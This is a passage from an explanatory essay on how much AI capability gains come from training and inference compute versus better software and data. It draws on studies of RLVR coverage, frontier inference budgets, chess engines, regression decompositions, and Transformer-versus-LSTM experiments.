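Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) that falling coverage can hide real gains. A model that solves a training problem once in eight attempts would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. Making the model more reliable on that problem can't raise coverage, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model produces. Most updates in ordinary training come from problems like this.

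Researchers trained a small Qwen mathematics model for 20 passes through the MATH training problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average accuracy on two harder benchmarks with one attempt rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Early in training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. The total still fell because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

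Luck may explain a few of the newly solved problems, because a model with a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 77 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues' second experiment does not rely on individual problems. They trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its coverage with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Too much training on problems the model could already solve therefore seems to explain at least part of what Yue and colleagues found.

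The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training and on the choice of practice problems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning raised coverage with 128 attempts only when pre-training had left room for improvement on the task and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pre-training often leaves too little room for improvement on standard mathematics and coding benchmarks. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning straight after pre-training raised coverage with 32 attempts. When the model had already studied worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly improved its accuracy on single attempts.

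Researchers still disagree. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a February review, called the debate unresolved. In July, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) again argued that ordinary reinforcement learning can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result, and frontier developers now use far more training than these experiments did.

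The trained model is better in any case for a user who has no way to check answers. The base model can match its 28 percent only in coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct, and this user can't tell which answer that is.

### Large budgets on seven benchmarks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covered much more capable models. The main experiment tested three generations of Anthropic's Opus models, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Earlier results on two cybersecurity tests brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

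Each run had a limit of 5 to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the working grew too long for the model to read at once, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary. In the main experiment, it could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended if another model judged at least three in a row to be essentially the same. The researchers ran each task five times with the model told whether each submission was correct, and five times without this feedback.

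Besides FrontierMath, the main benchmarks were Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), HealthBench (medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria), SWE-Bench Pro (real software problems) and TerminalBench (command-line tasks). The table compares the tested budget with the largest evaluators usually allow. Its last column is a rough conversion to a common scale, which assumes that scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the budget.

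| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

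The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading, because its usual budget was already close to the limit tested, and all six models were still improving when they reached that limit. Extra compute more clearly failed to help on HealthBench, where a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. In cybersecurity, all ten models given a set of 71 hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. Three of the five models given up to 100 million tokens for a simulated attack on a company network were also still improving.

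The margins of error on the two largest gains are almost as large as the gains. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 public problems, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems, and newer models may have seen some of the 12 during training.

### Feedback and the best submission

Feedback on whether an answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions raised the score by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

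Telling the model that its answer is wrong prompts it to try something else. Without this feedback, almost all runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept giving the same answer. But the feedback came from the answer key, which users don't have. McFadyen and colleagues describe much of the search on this benchmark as a series of short answers, so these runs were closer to repeated guessing with a verifier than to one long piece of reasoning.

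The scoring was generous even without feedback, since a run counted as successful if any of its submissions was correct, including one the model later replaced with a wrong answer. The scores therefore measure coverage within a run. Counting only the first or last submission lowered solve rates on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro was unaffected. In a small pilot, having a model choose between the submissions recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks.

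### Serial and parallel use at equal budgets

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs that split the same total budget. In the table, the ten runs count as a success if any of them solved the task. The last column gives the approximate total budget at which ten runs became better than one.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Ten runs become better at |
|---|---|---|---|
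| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

For this comparison, an answer on HealthBench counted as correct if it scored above the median of 0.38. Splitting the budget helped a lot on the two benchmarks where the model only answers a question. On the three where it works with tools, a run with a tenth of the budget often could not finish, and ten runs did better than one only when the total budget was very large.

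The comparison favours parallel runs in two ways. Ten runs get full credit if any one succeeds, although a user would have to identify which one did. Long runs also often stopped early because the model was repeating itself, so they may have left much of their budget unused. Even so, three of the newest models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6) did better on FrontierMath with one long run. The advantage of splitting the budget was generally smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks, which suggests that developers have made long runs more productive.

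Newer models could also solve more tasks than older ones on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which included the hacking puzzles. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solvable by a model only if at least two of the model's runs succeeded, to exclude single lucky successes. Newer models were also more reliable on the tasks they could solve, except on HealthBench. Savings in tokens were less consistent.

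Since the budgets were the same, more inference compute can't explain these differences between generations. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off sooner even though they could have used more tokens. The results show that a better model can achieve what a larger inference budget didn't. They don't show what made the newer models better, because those models differed in many ways, and their developers may have used more training compute as well as better methods.

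### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

In Adamczewski and Bloom's FrontierMath Erdős test, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures and the other four systems resolved none. All five had the same maximum budget. With so few successes, this is only weak evidence that Astra is better. If the systems were equally able, both successes would still go to the same system about one time in five.

Astra reportedly solved five conjectures across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000. One round at the full $300 per conjecture would cost $20,400. If most of the $220,000 went on Astra, it solved two and a half times as many conjectures as in one round, for over ten times the spending. That would be consistent with returns that grow roughly with the logarithm of compute, although five solutions are too few to establish a trend.

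Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, show how much the software around a model can matter. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported a score of 62.7 percent with its standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing context. Context is the material a model can use as it works, such as its notes on earlier moves. If a model loses track of what it has already tried, a long run could be little better than a series of fresh guesses.

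The two scores don't show whether Astra also used more compute in the second test. Better notes might let it finish in fewer steps or keep working productively for longer. A comparison at the same number of tokens and moves would separate these effects. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A fair test would need a base model, the reasoning model trained from it, and a large set of new problems with reliable answers. Each model would get the same range of compute budgets, spent either on one long run or on many shorter ones. Researchers would record coverage and the accuracy of the final answer. They would also need to measure compute in FLOP rather than by number of attempts, because attempts can differ greatly in length.

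If the base model's coverage matched the reasoning model's at equal compute, reinforcement learning would mainly have made correct answers easier to find. It would have done more than that if the reasoning model kept solving problems that the base model still failed with 100 times the compute. Testing several versions of the reasoning model, each trained with ten times as much reinforcement learning as the last, would also show whether Ord's estimate of 10,000 is accurate.

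Frontier developers have the models and records to run this test, but little reason to publish the results. Academic researchers could run it on small open models, like those Yue and colleagues used, but with more varied practice problems and much longer training. They would then have to find out whether the answer changes with scale.

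## How much of past progress compute explains

McFadyen and colleagues' tests couldn't separate the effect of more training compute from that of better methods and data, because developers tend to change all three at once. To separate the effects, researchers have to estimate what would have happened if only one had changed.

Some researchers fit an equation to the scores, training compute and release dates of many models. Others track how the compute needed to reach a fixed score changes over time. A more direct approach is to retrain old and new designs side by side.

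### Chess programs on old and new computers

Chess is the easiest case, because anyone can run the same program on a slow computer and a fast one. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, Hippke estimated that Stockfish, a leading modern program, could match Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat Kasparov in 1997, on an ordinary PC chip from 1994. The improvement in chess software was equivalent to roughly a hundredfold increase in computing power.

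Hippke also found that slow hardware hurt programs built on neural networks more than it hurt conventional programs. The benefit of a better program can therefore depend on the computer that runs it, which makes it hard to divide the credit for progress between software and hardware. Suppose a program's rating depends on its age and its computer's age as follows (the ratings are invented).

| | Old computer | New computer |
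|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| New program | 2,400 | 3,200 |

Upgrading both the computer and the program adds 1,200 points, but hardware's share of that gain depends on which the owner upgrades first. If the computer comes first, hardware adds 500 points (42 percent) and software then adds 700. If the program comes first, software adds 400 points and hardware then adds 800 (67 percent).

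A Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders in which the factors could be added. Here it gives hardware 650 points, or 54 percent. The average treats both factors evenly, but it doesn't predict the gain from running the old program on a new computer, which would be 500 points.

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Thompson, Ge and Manso estimated that computing power could explain 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, depending on the field. Steady gains in performance in these fields required exponential growth in computing power. The estimates come from historical records, in which software improved while computers got faster, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse in a statistical model.

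### Measuring software in units of compute

Researchers usually measure improvements in language model software by the training compute saved, because they can't move a finished model to a bigger training run the way Hippke could move a chess program to a faster machine.

Suppose an old training method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs 2.5 × 10²³. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. A developer who adopts it and also uses five times as much compute should get the same result as the old method would with 20 times as much. Effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by this gain, has therefore risen 20-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for ln 5 / ln 20, or 54 percent, of the increase, and software accounts for the rest.

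The calculation assumes that the new method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. It also counts as software progress anything that lowers the recorded compute, including distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. According to Anson Ho's newsletter essay for Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of a larger model called BERT and took 3 percent of the compute to train. That looks like a gain of more than 30×, but the 3 percent leaves out the training of BERT, without which DistilBERT couldn't have existed.

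Estimates based on a fixed score can depend heavily on the score chosen. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy halved about every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 percent halved every 0.67 months. The first rate reduces the compute needed about threefold a year, and the second would reduce it nearly 250,000-fold if it lasted a whole year. Only the best recent models could reach 88 percent, so a few releases close together probably determined that trend.

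For language models, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the saving for matching GPT-2's loss was 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. But GPT-2's loss is now easy to match.

### What separates 809 language models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, make a strong case for compute. They collected the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They then fitted the equation

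$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = a + 0.79\,\log_{10} C + \text{period} + \text{company} + \text{model}$$

where *y* is the score after a correction for guessing and *C* is training compute. The left-hand side is called the log-odds. Ten times as much compute raises it by 0.79, which would lift a score of 30 percent to about 49. The period term captures software progress that all developers share. The company term captures lasting differences between developers, and the model term is whatever remains.

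In a Shapley decomposition covering all 809 models, compute explained 32 percent of the variation. Unexplained differences between individual models made up 47 percent, and company effects and shared software progress accounted for the rest.

The paper's best-known figure, that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, comes from a separate calculation. Mertens and colleagues took the top models from the first and last periods in their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and split each model's score into the parts of the equation. Compute's share was 77 percent for Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on what level of compute one treats as zero. The change between the two models is easier to interpret, and the table gives it in log-odds. The last column compares an early model that scored above 15 percent with the smallest later model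 from a major developer that also did.

| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small model: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared software progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Among the top models, greater compute accounts for more than the entire improvement, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than expected for an OpenAI model. Among small models, software accounts for all of the improvement. Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Google's Flan-UL2 with one-fiftieth of the compute, and company methods contributed about as much as shared progress. Some companies use compute much more efficiently than others. The equation implies that Microsoft's models performed as well as small developers' models would have with 60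 times more compute.

The result for the frontier depends on two questionable choices of model. The first is Llama 2 70B, which starts the comparison well below the real frontier, because the much more capable GPT-4 came out in March 2023, also within the first period. The second is GPT-4.5, whose training compute of 10^27.6 FLOP is an outsider's estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. That is about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model. If GPT-4.5's true figure were ten times lower, compute's contribution with the same equation would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, still most of the total.

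Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without estimates from that website, ending with DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4.5. They report that compute remained the largest contributor, at 1.5. But they state a total of 2.5, while the contributions in their table add up to 1.2 and the two models' scores imply 1.8. They also seem to have estimated DeepSeek-V3's compute from all of its parameters, although it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only some of them for each token. That would overstate compute's contribution.

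### Why differences between models are not growth over time

Mertens and colleagues found that shared software progress explained at most 10 percent of the variation between models in any sample they analysed. Its contribution to overall progress could be larger, because an improvement that every developer adopts at once raises every score without changing the differences between models released at the same time.

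The result also depends on which models are in the sample. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, far more than the frontier gains in a year or two. This wide range increases how much of the variation in scores compute can explain. But most of the 809 models are modified versions of about 200 base models, and each modified version is assigned its base model's compute figure. Compute can't explain why two versions of the same base model score differently, so those differences end up in the model term.

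The share of progress attributed to "scale" reflects more than better hardware. By the paper's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which came out less than two years earlier. At 1.49× a year, chip performance per dollar would have roughly doubled in that time. Almost all of the 5,000-fold difference must therefore reflect higher spending, longer training and the fact that the two models came from different companies.

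### How fast software has improved

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, approached the problem by measuring growth over time. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute *F* according to

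$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* is the benefit of more compute, and *b* is the quality of the software. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within three Llama families. Each family used one set of algorithms and data, so differences within it should come mainly from compute. The average *k* was 0.168. With that value, *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

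The frontier as a whole gained 0.55 points a year, of which software contributed 0.297, a little over half. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to compute growing about 4.5× a year, close to the rate Epoch AI has measured directly.

However, *k* is very uncertain. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families, with only four models in each. Software's contribution at fixed compute could be from about 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, or from less than a fifth to about nine-tenths of the total. In terms of compute saved, the range is 1× to 50× a year, where 1× means no software progress.

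Ho's best guess in his essay is higher, at 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. He includes post-training, which most estimates capture poorly because developers publish little about the compute they use for it. Early reasoning models alone seem to have brought a gain of about 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Ho also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far better on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. This comparison needs no adjustment for compute and suggests software progress of 2× to 5× a year.

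Ho thinks training aimed at benchmarks probably inflates these rates somewhat. He trusts the general picture of severalfold savings each year more than any particular number.

If the gains from compute and software multiply, each rate of software progress implies a different split of the credit between them. The table assumes, as before, that training compute grows 5× a year and chip price-performance 1.49×. The shares are proportional to the logarithms of the annual growth factors.

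| Software progress per year | Share due to compute | Part of it due to cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 70% | 17% |
| 6× | 47% | 12% |
| 10× | 41% | 10% |
| 50× | 29% | 7% |

Across Ho's interval, compute's share of progress ranges from under a third to more than two-thirds. Cheaper chips account for less than a fifth of the total in every row.

Much of the apparent conflict between these estimates and Mertens and colleagues' results comes from how fast compute grew in their comparison. They found that shared software progress was worth 7.5× between their first and last periods, or about 3.5× a year, which is well within the range above. Compute grew 5,000-fold in their comparison, so it accounts for 81 percent of the combined gain. If compute had instead grown 5× a year over the same period, its share would have been about 56 percent.

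### When better laboratories also use more compute

Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) raises a more basic problem with an earlier paper that Ho co-wrote, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which put software progress in pre-training at about 3× a year. In the 2024 paper's equation, software quality depends only on the date. Taken literally, this means that all laboratories have equally good software at any given moment, which is clearly false.

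The differences in software matter because they are related to how much compute and data each company uses. A company decides how big a model to train after seeing how well its methods work. If the companies with the best software also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the gains from software to data and underestimates software progress. It overestimates software progress if companies with weaker software compensate by using more data.

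Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper, with true progress set at 45 percent a year. The estimate was 16.5 percent when software quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93 percent when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much he assumed software quality varies between laboratories.

One piece of evidence suggests that the estimate of 3× a year for software progress is too high. In the 2024 paper, the exponent for how fast loss falls with more data is about 0.04. In experiments that varied the amount of data while keeping the software the same, it was about 0.37. If the paper's equation understates the effect of data, it must attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. Whitfill's first-pass calculation is that the rate of software progress could be overstated by a factor of nine, in which case it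 would be about 13 percent a year instead of 3×.

He stresses that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 paper attributes the difference to the size of the models in its data. Ho nevertheless calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". His later method avoids part of the problem by estimating the benefit of compute within model families that share software, but it has to rely on three families from a single company. Mertens and colleagues let companies differ in efficiency, but assume each company's advantage is fixed over the whole period.

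### Retraining old and new designs

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the compute and the software. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report the MIT experiments behind the idea that the Transformer's advantage widens with scale. They wanted to find which inventions could account for the 22,000-fold saving that the 2024 paper implied for 2012 to 2023.

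Researchers began with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped its components for older ones one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. With an older activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, the model needed 1.17× as much compute. It needed 1.44× as much with an older way of encoding word order, and 1.87× as much with a simpler training procedure in place of the modern AdamW. Newer schedules for adjusting the size of each training step made almost no difference. Together, all the components tested reduced the compute needed by less than 10×.

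Multiplying the gains from separate improvements overstated their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.3, while the product of the individual results predicted a factor of 3.4. Old components can work well enough together even if each fits badly into a new design. The researchers compare this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in the original.

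They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it. They trained both at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In a revised version of the paper, these figures are 7.9 and 29.

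The gap widens because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Under a scaling law, the part of the loss above its floor is proportional to *C*^−*α*. In the revised paper, *α* is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If one solves for the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with compute *C*, the compute-equivalent gain turns out to grow as

$$G(C) \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx C^{\,0.39}$$

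Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. Between 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the formula predicts that the advantage grows by a factor of about 3.7, which matches the increase from 7.9× to 29×.

A second change also brought larger savings at larger scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. In 2022, DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues calculated, without running an experiment, that the benefit of following the newer advice is nearly 10× at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

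When the results are extended to the scale assumed for the 2025 frontier, the total gain over the LSTM is 21,400×. Switching from the LSTM to an older type of Transformer contributed 846×, and better balancing model size against the amount of training text contributed nearly 10×. Together, these two changes account for 91 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Without them, the gain would be about 2.5×.

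For the period up to 2023, the original paper gives a total gain of 6,930×, with 89 percent from the two changes. The revised version cuts the total to 3,360× but puts their share at 88 percent. The estimate of their share has therefore held up better than the estimate of the total gain.

### How far the extrapolation can stretch

None of the training runs used more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the extrapolation to 2025 covers roughly five orders of magnitude. For the LSTM, it covers more than ten. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, but a gain of 21,400× at 2 × 10²³ FLOP means that an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match the Transformer.

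Small changes in the slopes therefore have large effects. The two exponents differ by only 0.026, and in the revised paper the researchers made this gap a quarter larger or smaller while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP the same. The total gain up to 2023 then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed the gap without keeping any measured loss fixed, the gain ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case.

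The statistical error in each exponent is at most 0.001. The main source of uncertainty is that developers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, while hardly anyone has tried to do the same for LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a standard setting, lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, and there may be similar improvements that nobody has looked for at larger scales. LSTMs might have a steeper slope if they received equal attention. In earlier research, one comparison of speech models also found a steeper slope for Transformers, but some studies of other designs found little difference.

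The experiments also left out better data and post-training. Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other papers to judge how much data might matter. One carefully selected dataset reportedly made training about 10 times as efficient, although most common web datasets in that comparison were within a factor of three of one another. Better data could easily account for the gap between 3,360× and the 22,000× they set out to explain. But the 22,000× comes from the kind of estimate that Whitfill criticises, so matching it wouldn't prove much.

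This omission matters most for recent models. If Millidge is right that most software progress comes from better data, experiments that use one fixed dataset miss most of it. They also measure loss on ordinary web text, not performance on the mathematics and programming tasks that developers now focus on. Gundlach and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about the decade up to 2023 than about the years since.

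### Why no single percentage is right

If the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, part of the progress is due to compute and software jointly. According to the formula above, if training compute grew 5× a year and nobody invented anything, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would still grow about 1.9× a year.

Whether to credit this gain to compute or to the Transformer is a matter of convention. If measured software progress totals 10× a year and the joint gain accounts for a factor of 1.9 of that, compute's share of progress is 41 percent if we credit the gain to software and 57 percent if we credit it to compute. A Shapley decomposition would divide the gain between the two, but the result would still depend on the starting point and on how much compute had grown.

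Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline can matter. They imagine a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design. Software efficiency in this series improves by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, because they assume that the mixture-of-experts design saves the same factor of two at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn against multiplying a software factor by a compute factor when software gains depend on scale.

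Researchers could still answer narrower questions, such as what a developer could achieve with 2019's methods and today's compute, or with today's methods and 2019's compute. They would need an experiment that varied model design, training data and compute independently. Millidge proposes varying the first two at a fixed level of compute. Testing old and new designs with old and new data at five levels of compute, from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, would give 20 combinations. Each would need equally careful tuning and the same post-training, and researchers would have to score the models on new benchmark questions as well as on loss.

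If the advantage of new designs kept growing by about 2.4× with every tenfold increase in compute, Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation would be much more credible. If that advantage levelled off, most of the measured gains since 2012 would need another explanation. A large advantage for new data at every scale would support Millidge. If the data advantage shrank in larger models, that would suggest that compute can partly make up for mediocre data.

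Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, which were released in 2017, so a large laboratory could use far more compute. But even 10²² FLOP is a tiny fraction of what Grok 4 used. Developers could help supply the missing evidence at that scale by publishing how fast their own training has become more efficient, one of the figures Cunningham and colleagues ask them to release.

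## Progress in periods when training compute grew slowly

If training compute is the main driver of AI progress, models should improve more slowly when that compute grows slowly. Nobody has deliberately frozen compute to test this, but several models since late 2024 have been better than one would expect from their training compute. They are only a rough test, partly because developers seldom publish their compute, and partly because "training compute" usually means only the final run that produces a model. It leaves out the compute used for earlier experiments and for answering questions once the model is finished.

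### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to raise training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, despite being better at many useful tasks such as coding and search.

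Epoch AI reasoned from the cost of the two stages of training and from what OpenAI had time to do, and the article gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the methods behind reasoning models, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute and was far cheaper. If pre-training costs $200 million and post-training $2 million, tripling pre-training compute adds $400 million, compared with $4 million for post-training.

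Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, so a model that would have cost $202 million might cost $22 million. It offers these numbers as illustrations. The saving depends on the benchmark, and the data behind it are limited.

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5 and used more compute than ever. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and compute for experiments. Each reinforcement-learning experiment takes more compute with a bigger model, and people need time to build the practice tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently beating OpenAI's at coding.

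OpenAI was also short of chips. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of compute to continue the old pattern. Josh You of Epoch AI told the site that such a run would take at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total. OpenAI might have had to tie up half its chips for three months while it also needed them for users and experiments. Josh You thought that "would be pretty irresponsible".

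GPT-5 was an extreme case of something more general. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. The most compute-intensive models grew about 5× a year, which compounds to about 56× over the same period. If capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, as in Ho and colleagues' equation, then

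$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 56} \approx 0.27$$

so growth in training compute contributed at most about a quarter as much to these models as the usual trend would suggest. The two trends differ because the biggest models often weren't the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals, and Transformer reports that reviewers didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

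OpenAI's smaller final training run is evidence against judging a model by the size of that run, but it is weaker evidence against the broader claim about total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development (R&D), which covers experiments as well as final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If each dollar also bought 1.49 times as much computing, R&D compute grew about 2.7-fold in the year that OpenAI shrank its final run.

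Those totals come from press projections of OpenAI's spending and from a guess that the company writes off its research chips over two years. If the write-off period were four years, the 2024 total would be about $7 billion and the growth in compute about 1.9-fold. Either way, the final training run is a small part of the budget. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, and Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less. GPT-4.5's run would therefore have taken less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute for 2024.

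Epoch AI didn't expect final training runs to stay small. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would match pre-training compute within about eight months, and enlarging it further would then take a lot of compute. With many more chips on the way, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. You, for his part, didn't expect a pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

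GPT-6 Astra has since come out, but there seems to be no reliable public estimate of the training compute for it or any other leading 2026 model. In November 2026 Globaia, which publishes charts of AI trends, still listed the first publicly announced training run above 10²⁷ FLOP as something to watch for. So nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the prediction about GPT-6 was right.

### The faster rise since reasoning models

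The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, while models without reasoning have gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI's trend for training compute shows no matching change, and Epoch AI still describes it as growth of 5× a year since 2020. Suppose that training compute were the only thing that mattered and that fivefold growth bought six points. Fourteen points a year would then take growth of

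$$5^{14/6} \approx 43$$

times a year. Nothing suggests that developers came anywhere near that.

The supply of new chips grew more slowly after reasoning models appeared. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. That is still very fast, so this is not a case of progress on a fixed supply, but the timing is the opposite of what we would expect if progress simply followed the supply of computing power.

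An apparent change of slope may not be real, especially if someone looks for it after seeing the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for one more carefully on four measures: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

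A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the early data only, compared its predictions with what came next, then added one more observation and repeated this. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over the six months after each fit.

On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the test is better evidence that progress sped up than of its current rate.

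WeirdML V2 was the exception and showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted its whole history best. Models in this test get only five chances to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. But the data begin only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change may have occurred that was too small to detect.

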